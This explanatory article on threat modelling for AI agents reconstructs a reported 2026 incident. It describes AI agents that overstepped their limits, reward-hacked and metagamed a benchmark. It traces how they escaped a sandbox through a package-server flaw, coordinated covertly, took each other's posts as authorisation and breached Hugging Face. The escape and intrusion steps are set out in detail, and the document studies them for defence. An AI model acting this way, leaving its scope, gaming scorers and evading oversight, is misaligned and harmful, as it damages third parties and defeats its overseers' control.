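# Cyber threat modelling for AI agents that turn narrow tasks into long attacks

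## What a threat model assumes about the attacker

Threat modelling is the part of computer security in which an organisation works out in advance what could harm its systems. The resulting threat model is a structured account of who or what could do the harm, by which paths, and what stands in the way. Firms use it to decide where to spend money and effort, such as which flaw to patch first, which accounts need a second login factor, and which logs somebody should read. For most of the practice's history, threat models assumed that attackers were people, acting alone or in groups. They now also have to cover AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can act and respond to the results. Criminals can use such agents to speed up their intrusions, and in July 2026 agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

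### How a firm builds one

One example is a small firm that sells booking software. Its customers log in to a web application. Its developers keep the source code in a repository, and a build service installs each approved change in the firm's cloud account, which also holds the customer database.

An analyst first identifies the assets worth protecting, which here are the database, the code, the cloud credentials and the firm's ability to stay online. The analyst then maps the trust boundaries. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, places a trust boundary wherever content, authority or state moves between parties that differ in privilege or in how far others trust them. This definition also fits older systems. The booking firm has an obvious boundary where the public internet meets the web application. An easily missed boundary lies between the code repository and the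 cloud, because anyone who can change the code can, through the build service, change what runs in the cloud.

Then the analyst asks what could cross those boundaries. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, provides a common vocabulary for this step. A threat source causes threat events, each of which exploits a weakness, or vulnerability. A series of events over time makes up a scenario, and an attack path is the ordered steps through it from a starting position to a harmful result. At the booking firm, an attacker might use a developer's stolen password to get into the repository, find a cloud credential that someone left in a build script, and use that credential to reach the database. The guide recommends analysing vulnerabilities together, which matters here because the credential in the script does no damage until somebody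 gets into the repository.

Controls interrupt a path, such as a second login factor for developers or a cloud credential that cannot read the database. After listing the paths and controls, the analyst estimates likelihood and impact. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that an event starts and the chance that, once started, it does harm. Suppose the analyst estimates a one in ten chance that someone tries the stolen-password path in the coming year, and a one in five chance that such an attempt reaches the database. NIST's guide prescribes no formula for combining the two, but the simplest way is to multiply them, which gives a one in fifty chance for the year. The firm then weighs that chance against the cost of losing the database.

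The firm can test its own controls, which mostly determine the one-in-five figure, but the one-in-ten figure is a guess about people it doesn't know. For an adversary, the guide bases the second estimate on intent, capability and targeting (how deliberately the adversary singles out the organisation).

### STRIDE, the kill chain and ATT&CK

Analysts use a few standard aids to avoid missing threats. One is STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst asks how each of these could happen in each part of the system. For example, the analyst might ask whether someone could pose as a customer in the web application (spoofing), slip a change into the repository (tampering), or use an ordinary developer account to gain control of the cloud account (elevation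 of privilege).

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into a kill chain of seven ordered phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (a channel back to the intruder), and actions on objectives. An intruder might research the booking firm's developers, send one of them a malicious document, take over that developer's laptop and work from there towards the database. A defender who blocks any one phase stops that attempt.

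MITRE (2026), the American organisation that maintains ATT&CK, describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real-world observation. The booking firm's analyst would go through the entries on cloud systems and ask whether the firm could prevent or notice each one. MITRE revises ATT&CK as attacks change. According to its *Updates* (2026), the April 2026 version split the defence evasion category into two, stealth and the impairment of defences.

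### The person behind the techniques

A list of attack techniques applies fairly well to AI agents, because a stolen password gives the same access whoever uses it. The problem is what analysts assume about the attacker.

Threat models take the attacker's intent for granted. NIST grades an adversary's intent from very low to very high, and even at the lowest grade the adversary "seeks to usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organisation's resources. The scale has no grade for a capable party that wants nothing from the organisation.

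Assumptions about the attacker's attention and time are harder to find in writing, but they follow from the history. Hutchins and colleagues recall that the first network threats were self-propagating programs, and that antivirus tools considerably reduced the risk from them. They were more worried about skilled teams who ran intrusions by hand over months or years, with "hands on the keyboard" inside the victim's network. Defenders could therefore assume, roughly, that automated attacks took little effort but could not adapt, and that adaptive attacks were scarce because each used up an expert's working day. Threat models did not need to state that such an expert sleeps, follows a few leads at a time and will not spend a month on a booking firm. The same economics support the paper's claim that intruders must reuse their tools and infrastructure to make an intrusion worthwhile, which gives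 defenders a recurring trace to look for.

The kill chain explicitly describes an attack as a sequence of phases. The intruder must complete each phase to reach the objective, so one working control is enough to stop the attack. This reasoning is sound for one intruder with one plan. It is less reassuring when many attempts run in parallel and share what they find, because blocking one attempt may only help the others avoid that control.

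Finally, threat models assume that insiders are people. NIST's list of threat sources puts insiders, trusted insiders and privileged insiders under individuals. The assumption still appears in work on AI. In *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency survey how advanced AI affects power grids, hospitals and similar systems. They list human-paced decision-making among the old assumptions that AI undermines, but their adversary model consists of opportunists, insider-enabled actors, criminal groups, hacktivists and state-sponsored groups.

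After an operation by its own agents, OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction, proceed linearly, or are limited by human attention and coordination. OpenAI has some interest in presenting its own containment failure as a lesson for everybody. Still, if the operation ran as its report describes, each of those assumptions failed at least once.

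### The same model with a shell, a token and a route

A language model by itself produces text. In a chat window, a person reads that text and chooses whether to run any commands it contains. To make an AI agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that reads part of the output as commands, runs them, and adds the results to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it. An agent run is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) lists the features of agents that matter for security: tool use, planning that carries over from step to step, and actions that affect systems, identities or data.

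How much an agent can do depends on its action access, meaning the tools, credentials and network routes through which it can change systems. Suppose the booking firm wants help with a failing build. In a chat window, the model may point out that the build script contains a cloud credential, and a developer reads the remark. If the firm instead runs the same model as an agent on the build machine, the model gets a shell (a program that executes typed commands), a token (a string that the repository accepts as proof of identity) and a network route to the cloud account. When the agent outputs a command to try the credential, the command runs unless something outside the model prevents it.

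The agent needs the shell to run anything, the token or some other credential for the repository to accept its request, and the route for the request to arrive. But routes can be indirect. The firm may block the build machine's egress (its traffic to the outside) and still let it fetch software packages from an internal server that can itself reach the internet. The agent then has transitive access, meaning it can use the server to reach systems it cannot reach directly.

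The list of assets within reach can be long. The firm in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for assigning permissions task by task, has source code, project tickets, customer records, a data warehouse, staff chat, email, code execution and access to the open internet. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which covers agents that delegate work to one another, also includes the audit trail, because a firm needs logs it can trust to establish which agent did what.

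An agent's scope is the set of systems and actions that its task authorises, as distinct from its action access. A task to repair the build does not authorise reading customer records, even if the agent's credentials permit it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) identifies this gap as the fundamental problem: operators give agents more authority than their tasks need, and cannot easily reduce it without breaking something. One response is to design for the agent's access and ignore the model's character. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explicitly takes this approach, covering only "the threats of delegated action, not of model output" and setting aside whether the model is well behaved. This is sensible for building controls, which should hold either way. It is less useful for estimating likelihood, because how often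 an agent leaves its scope depends a good deal on the model.

### Four threat sources

Koch, an independent researcher, sorts the resulting risks into three channels. The paper synthesizes agency assessments, industry reports and other research but makes no measurements of its own, so the model is best read as a way of sorting risks and doesn't show how common each one is.

In Koch's first channel, attackers use agents for the slow parts of an intrusion, such as researching the target, wording lures, adapting known exploits and deciding what to do after getting in. Koch calls this attack compression, a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that a step requires. The booking firm's small size therefore protects it less than before, because an attacker can now target it with less effort.

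In the next channel, the attacker compromises a firm's own agents, along with their credentials, memory and connections to other services. *Bounded Agents* assumes that the attacker can plant instructions in material the agent will read, take over one component in a chain of agents and tools, or learn the limits by watching which actions succeed. An attacker need not break into anything to begin, since a customer of the booking firm could try to plant instructions in an ordinary support ticket.

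Koch's remaining channel does not require an attacker. A legitimate agent exceeds its remit because its goal was ambiguous, it had too much autonomy or its approvals were weak. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 published systems through which users grant permissions to agents. Ten of them guard against a "benign but fallible" agent, while six state no threat model. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* says that the same preventive measures work against a misaligned model and a compromised agent. That seems right for limits on access, but less obviously so for an investigation, where the firm needs to know whether there is an attacker to look for.

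In all three channels, either somebody means the firm harm or the agent is the firm's own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security exercises got out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings before the intrusion. In OpenAI's threat model, this is a legitimate agent exceeding its remit, but no channel covers it in Hugging Face's, because no criminal had pointed the agents at the company and the company did not run them. A firm therefore needs a fourth channel for another organisation's agents that nobody directed at it.

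| Threat source | Who runs the agent | Who intends harm to the firm | What the firm can do about the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker who uses agents | The attacker | The attacker | Very little, beyond defending its own systems |
| The firm's own agent, compromised | The firm | Whoever compromised it | Cut its access, revoke its credentials, stop the run |
| The firm's own agent, beyond its scope | The firm | Nobody | Cut its access, revoke its credentials, stop the run |
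| Another organisation's undirected agent | The other organisation | Nobody | Ask the operator to stop it, once the firm knows who that is |

The fourth row matters for the likelihood estimate, the booking firm's one-in-ten figure, but adds little to the choice of controls. From inside the victim's network, an intrusion looks much the same whoever is behind it, and the defences overlap. OpenAI puts least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication first.

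NIST lists four types of threat source: adversaries, accidents, structural failures and environmental events. Its general definition covers an undirected agent, because it includes situations that accidentally exploit a vulnerability, and NIST invites organisations to adapt the list. But the printed categories are narrower. Accidents are errors that individuals make in their everyday duties, structural failures involve resources that the organisation controls, and environmental events are disasters and infrastructure outages. An analyst who classes the agent as an adversary will rate its intent and targeting at or near the bottom of the scale, and may well arrive at a low likelihood however capable the agent is. Classing it as an accident means using historical evidence and a range of effects, without assessing capability. There is very little historical evidence. The Hugging Face case shows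 that this threat source exists, but it involved a research prototype with safeguards switched off and doesn't provide a rate for ordinary firms.

Assumptions about how attackers choose targets can also be wrong. An intruder who wants money picks victims by what they are worth, so a small booking firm can reasonably hope to rank low. But OpenAI says its agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions to their test exercises. A firm is exposed to this kind of attack if it holds, or appears to hold, something useful for a task it has never heard of. NIST's guide lets an organisation exclude a threat event if it has identified no adversary with the necessary capability. An analyst who looks only for people with a reason to attack the booking firm could therefore exclude an attack by such an agent.

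## How a benchmark task led to the breach of Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking skill. In each of its 898 tasks, an AI agent must write a working exploit for a specified software flaw and prove success by obtaining a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark on several of its models in July 2026. About four days after the first of those agents reached the internet, some of them had administrator-level access to computers at Hugging Face, which had no part in running the test.

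### The test environment

To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran them without the protections it uses in its commercial products. The agents had no classifiers to block dangerous requests, no production system prompt with instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model to review risky actions. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model of comparable scale.

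Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them all isolated from one another.

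Each agent worked in its own container, a walled-off environment for running programs, with a shell but no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI hosted a package server, Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. The agents could reach this server, which could reach the internet. The booking firm's build machine had the same arrangement.

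### Out through the package server

To get any further, the agents needed a route to the internet. One agent tried to connect directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. It then exploited the package server through server-side request forgery, a class of flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to places the user chooses. This is an example of transitive access, because the agent reached the internet through a machine that was allowed to connect to it.

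Agents in earlier training runs had used the same class of flaw in May, and in late June others had made themselves administrators of the package server. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about, but other flaws remained. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI dates the first successful connection from the rebuilt server to 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when an agent reached a public bug-tracking site. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the case on his blog, counted eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the notes for JFrog's corrected version.

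The package server also ended the agents' isolation from one another. It did not separate its users' activity, so agents could see traces of other agents installing packages. On 8 July they began leaving notes for each other on the server. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined what became the main board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message there.

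Once the agents crossed OpenAI's boundary between one run and the next, a password or technique that one agent found was available to all the others on the board, so no single agent needed to complete the whole attack path.

### A launchpad and fourteen tokens

The agents could now send requests to the outside world, but they had no outside computer on which to run programs. On 9 July, an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put on the internet. The application ran a related benchmark, CyberGym, so it was designed to run code that people submitted. The agent exploited it and by 11:34 UTC had shown that its code ran as root, with full control of the container. By evening, two agents had an interactive session in the container.

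They found no solutions in it, but they gained a place outside OpenAI's network from which to launch attacks. The weakness was an exposed service that ran code from strangers, and the breached boundary belonged to Modal's customer. Modal has confirmed that its own platform and the isolation between its customers were not breached.

The same evening, the agents found a leaked credential in a public archive of pasted text. They used it to get into one user's account at a company that stores software files, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Until 13 July, the agents kept attack files, further credentials and data from Hugging Face in the account. They did not need to exploit a flaw in Organization 1's systems, because the credential was valid.

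The agents still lacked an identity that Hugging Face would accept. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. All were valid and had write access. The agent posted them to the message board. Over the rest of that day, agents also tried to create accounts, and OpenAI has told Wijk and colleagues that it saw none succeed.

On their own, the 14 tokens only let their holders do what ordinary users of the site can do, such as upload a dataset. A company that hosts other people's datasets has to expect some bad uploads.

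### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses programs called workers to open and process the datasets that users upload. These workers ran in the company's production environment and could access production credentials. Files from any user therefore crossed an easily missed trust boundary into machines that held the company's own secrets.

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a worker opened a dataset file crafted by an agent and returned the contents of files on its own disk, including credentials. The weakness was file disclosure through unsafe handling of untrusted data. At that point the agents had not run any commands on Hugging Face's machines, but live production credentials were on the message board less than half an hour later.

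The agents gained command execution at 16:07 UTC the same day through template injection, in which a program treats text from a user as instructions. One agent had already confirmed the flaw but held back from using it, and another used it soon afterwards. The agents then installed a small control program on the workers. It picked up instructions from a public Hugging Face dataset and returned results the same way. The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

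A worker has limited authority, so an agent needed more privileges to go further. Hugging Face runs its workers on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over a group of machines called a cluster. An agent used the credentials and permissions available from one compromised worker to get into a more privileged program, and from there it gained root access to the underlying machine. Shortly before midnight, an agent read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which revealed about 54 destinations.

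Early on 12 July, agents created new workloads in two connected clusters, and at least one of these workloads had full access to the host machine. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. However, in the cluster where OpenAI most specifically calls the access "administrator-equivalent", the agents had only a read-only view of the inventory. The new workloads are better evidence that the agents could make changes.

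According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, once the agents could run commands, they progressed mostly by using exposed service credentials. The sequence of events supports that reading, since most of the important steps after 16:07 on 11 July consisted of finding a credential and working out what it gave access to.

One such credential, found among the cluster's secrets, was a key to the virtual private network (VPN) that protected Hugging Face's code repositories. The VPN admits only enrolled machines, so late on 12 July the agents used the key to enrol the launchpad, a Modal customer's container, in Hugging Face's corporate network. Two hours later they had downloaded four private repositories.

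On 13 July they also changed a private repository, opened a draft request to merge code and triggered the automated build. Someone with that access could try to insert a change into Hugging Face's products, as in the booking firm's path from the repository to the cloud. The draft was closed without a merge or a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

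### Scale and damage

Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in the evaluation. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

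Hugging Face published its own analysis of the attack on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It describes about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into some 6,280 clusters, that the agent took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That averages about 160 actions an hour over four and a half days, but the pace was uneven. Hugging Face's interactive replay of the same log, also titled *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, marks a spike on the third day, 11 July.

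Most of those actions achieved nothing. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud service in a mode that simulates the action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that it was mapping what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". His remark applies only to the destructive calls, and the agents did copy data and take credentials.

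A third set of evidence comes from two public repositories that the agents were using for storage, rather than from either company's logs. A threat-intelligence team noticed the repositories during the attack. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the team describes 544 stored objects from a period of about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. They included dozens of separately named tool families and four different systems for controlling compromised machines. One well-organised intruder would hardly need four such systems, so this fits with many agents building tools in parallel and often duplicating one another's work.

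Agents stole credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, along with dozens of keys to outside services. They took far less customer content. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and had read some operational records of search queries. One file, a 731-megabyte private CyberGym dataset, came from a user's account. Agents also exposed some private material by storing copies in public repositories. At least one archive was encrypted, but a GPT-5.6 agent put a few rows of another private dataset into a public dataset.

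The harm to the other third parties was fairly limited. OpenAI has found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the misuse of one account, and at Modal the agents controlled one customer's container. The breaches at OpenAI itself were more serious. On 13 July, agents stole the key that its package server uses to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents became administrators of one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, though OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the Hugging Face chain.

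### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face mostly refers to "the agent", while OpenAI describes many agents in separate evaluation runs. Both descriptions are reasonable given what each company could observe. Hugging Face saw a single campaign that came largely through one launchpad, and OpenAI had the records of the individual runs. The difference matters to defenders because stopping one of 700 participants does not stop the campaign.

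The attack apparently did not depend on its central coordinators either. By the morning of 12 July, a large share of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. They could not establish why the runs ended. That night, the agents enrolled the launchpad in Hugging Face's private network, and after midnight they took the source code.

The accounts also date the attack differently. Hugging Face's log starts on 9 July, two days before OpenAI first records an agent reading secrets from a Hugging Face worker. Most of this gap arises because Hugging Face counts the agents' activity on the launchpad as the first stage of the campaign. Even so, the log begins about six hours before the first code execution that OpenAI records on the launchpad. Hugging Face also counted submissions to the benchmark application, so the early entries may be failed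 attempts.

OpenAI's account of the launchpad also leaves a detail unexplained. The main text describes an application that required no authentication, but the event table says agents shared a key for CyberGym along with instructions for the exploit. Perhaps the key was for some other part of the service. Whether the customer had no authentication or authentication that failed makes little difference to the sequence of events, but it matters more to anyone who runs a similar application.

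Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, listed two ways of running code through a dataset. The later timeline replaced one of them with the file disclosure that exposed the worker's secrets. OpenAI's technical report agrees with the later timeline. That version is probably the one to use, because Hugging Face wrote the first within days of the attack, before it knew who was responsible.

The accounts also differ on why the agents broke in. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI largely agrees. Wijk and colleagues conclude the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

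Nobody has yet publicly reconciled these accounts. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They relied heavily on AI systems to sort more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their totals are estimates. Hugging Face's total covers only the actions it could recover. The "actions" in its log and the "messages" on the board are also different units that can't be converted into each other.

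### Small weaknesses with four owners

The agents' path ran through services at OpenAI, Modal, Organization 1 and Hugging Face. At two of these organisations, the weakness belonged to a customer or user. The table compares what each weakness would allow by itself with what the agents got from it.

| Weakness | Where it lay | What it allows by itself | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package server that could be made to send requests anywhere | OpenAI | Unapproved internet access from a test | A route to other companies |
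| No separation between the server's users | OpenAI | Notes passed between test runs | A shared store of discoveries |
| A public application that ran submitted code | A Modal customer | Control of one benchmark container | A launchpad outside OpenAI |
| A leaked account credential | A user of Organization 1 | Misuse of one storage account | Space for tools and stolen data |
| Fourteen leaked user tokens | Hugging Face users | Uploads under other people's names | A way to submit a hostile dataset |
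| Unsafe processing of datasets | Hugging Face | Stolen secrets and command execution on a worker | A position inside production |
| Powerful credentials within a worker's reach | Hugging Face | Nothing, until somebody controls a worker | Clusters, the private network and source code |

Not all of these are minor. A flaw that lets any user with upload rights run commands on production machines is serious wherever it occurs. The word "minor" fits the leaked credentials and the Modal application much better. It also fits the last row, which resembles the credential in the booking firm's build script.

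NIST's advice to analyse vulnerabilities together is hard to apply here because none of the four organisations could have mapped the whole attack path in advance. Hugging Face could not have known about OpenAI's package server, and OpenAI had no reason to list a stranger's application on Modal.

Hugging Face could still have found its own part of the path without knowing the rest. An analyst there could have started with an attacker who has a valid user token and uploads a hostile file, and then asked what that file could reach. The last three rows follow from that question. The first four rows matter mostly for judging how likely such an attacker is to appear and how much work it has already done elsewhere.

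### What the case can't settle

OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to persist at its work and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. Some of that training took place while agents were already using the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet, so the model had something like practice in this environment. An agent without that history might not have looked for the same route, or might have taken longer to find it.

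The assignment was also unusual, because OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. Repairing a build or answering customers is much less like an intrusion. Safeguards should also make intrusions less frequent. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production ChatGPT setup and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That result is self-reported and comes from the same benchmark, so it doesn't show how the agents would behave in an ordinary firm.

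The breach is harder to attribute entirely to one unusual prototype because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved. Like the research model, it ran without the safeguards that customers get. The research model had found most of the attack path, but one of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced the template injection, which was among the hardest steps, and ran code on a Hugging Face worker. Hugging Face's permissions then blocked that agent's attempts to read the cluster's secrets.

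## Why a narrow task can grow into an attack

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Each agent had to exploit one flaw in one program, and its instructions ruled out other methods. An agent with such a task can still end up on a third party's servers through goal expansion, in which it adds unassigned aims, such as getting a password, finding a network route or controlling a machine, because they seem useful for its assigned one. Goal expansion had already begun to happen in May 2026, on a task unrelated to hacking.

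### A spreadsheet with links the agent couldn't open

On 8 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to several files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't retrieve because it had no internet access. OpenAI says it did not mean to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make the package server fetch outside material through the same class of flaw that agents exploited in July, but the attempt failed.

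This case shows the whole mechanism. The agent's task was scored, and the intended way to get a good score was blocked. The agent looked for other tools in its environment, and the package server was one of the few it could reach. It then sought internet access so that it could finish the spreadsheet. Persistence mattered too, because an agent that gave up at the first dead link would never have started testing the server for weaknesses.

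Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the package server asking for it. On 13 May, a separate agent in the same training experiment, this one with internet access, needed the same file. When public searches failed, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched there, using an access token that a Hugging Face user had leaked. This was two months before the breach of Hugging Face.

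Words like "guessed" describe the model's chain of thought, the text in which it writes out options and reasons before it acts. Investigators rely on this text because it is usually the most direct evidence of why an agent took a step. It may not capture everything, and OpenAI says that auditors need techniques beyond reading it.

### How training can reward the detour

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designer did not intend. In an old example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of cheating by language models consists of finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code. OpenAI also points out that users often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

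This habit can grow during reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. One common version weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the average for that task.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a working task. Fifty honest attempts score 1, one attempt that steals the answer also scores 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.51, so each success is 0.49 above average, and the honest successes outweigh the theft by fifty to one. If the task is broken and only the theft scores 1, the average falls to 0.01 and the theft is the only attempt above it, by 0.99. An attempt that correctly reports the task as impossible scores 0, the same as a careless failure.

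The sums are only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't describe its training in this much detail, but they suggest why a few broken tasks could do a lot of damage. OpenAI says that it tries to repair such tasks, and that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to guarantee, at the scale of its training, that an agent can solve every problem in the intended way.

Its investigators found cases in which training had rewarded this sort of detour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and could only send it inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the library was stored, copied the original into its answer and received a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, although the site offered no way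 to set that time. It discovered that its browser ran with full privileges, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

OpenAI then reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model behind most of the July attack, and found that as the run went on, agents increasingly probed their environment in ways that went beyond the task. Willison suspects the key to what went wrong is that the behaviour arose while OpenAI was training a new model. The trend fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI reports no comparison run without the broken tasks. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model later did.

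One training run can't be the whole explanation, because other models cheat too. GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model, powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that METR couldn't confidently assess Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The research model probably had an unusually strong form of this common tendency.

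### Unsolved tasks and long runs

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark, but OpenAI found that they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Part of that gap must come from running time. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't solve it keeps running and has more chances to find the board. Persistence is supposed to work this way, so this doesn't undermine the explanation, but the figure can't separate the effect of a hopeless task from the effect of a long run. Reasoning effort raises the same problem, since agents with larger reasoning allowances joined the board more often.

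An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, yet ExploitGym's developers put the impossible share even higher, at 30 to 40 per cent, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. This may be because they count tasks that nobody can solve through the specified flaw, whereas OpenAI's scorer checked only for the flag. Agents may therefore have solved some of those tasks by other means.

The agent that started the main board had one of these tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, it worked out that its target program discarded the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. It had already noticed that many other agents were using the same package server, and it left a message asking them for ideas.

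Hopeless tasks don't explain why the agents went as far as breaking into Hugging Face. Within hours of the board's creation, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it then. They carried on because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had also used the intended flaw. This was a reasonable reading of the rules, since *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes an instruction that exploitation through "an unrelated vulnerability or technique" does not count. But OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI calls this a failed metagame, where metagaming means reasoning explicitly about how a test or training process works in order to maximise the reward.

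The rule against shortcuts made the easy cheat look worthless but didn't make the task easier to solve honestly, so agents looked for a more elaborate cheat that would make an illegitimately captured flag look legitimate. Their aim moved from exploiting a program to producing a flag, then to satisfying a scorer, and then to finding out how the scorer worked, at which point another company's servers could seem relevant.

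### What the agents knew

Many of the agents understood that the attack went beyond the limits of their task, yet almost all of the 533 agents established on the board joined in. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and concluded that it should continue.

Both findings have a narrower basis than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood they were doing something unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often did, but they did not measure how often. The high rate of participation applies to 533 agents that were already a long way from their task, since they had found an unsanctioned message board and stayed on it. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation never did that.

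Agents on the board influenced one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The second agent had no power to authorise anything, but the first had apparently begun to take its permissions from the board instead of from its original instructions.

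Some agents read about the attack, called it unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering, even though their group was breaking into the company's servers at the time. The first agent dropped the idea. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

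Some of this behaviour doesn't fit reward hacking very well, because a reward-hacking agent tries to maximise its own score. Agents on the board volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. OpenAI's explanation is that it trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and they carried the habit over to channels it never approved. That seems plausible, though OpenAI has not shown it by experiment. Whatever the cause, an agent's ability to state its scope correctly is weak evidence that it will stay within that scope.

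### Solutions or clues about the scorer

OpenAI's technical report says the agents went to Hugging Face for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they went mainly for clues about the scorer. They base this on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour on 11 July. An AI system tagged each transcript with every motive it could detect, and almost all had several. It judged the main motive to be information about the scorer for around 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' recorded runs for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want recorded runs to copy an answer or to see what the scorer had accepted.

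A simpler argument also supports their view. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to try to steal solutions.

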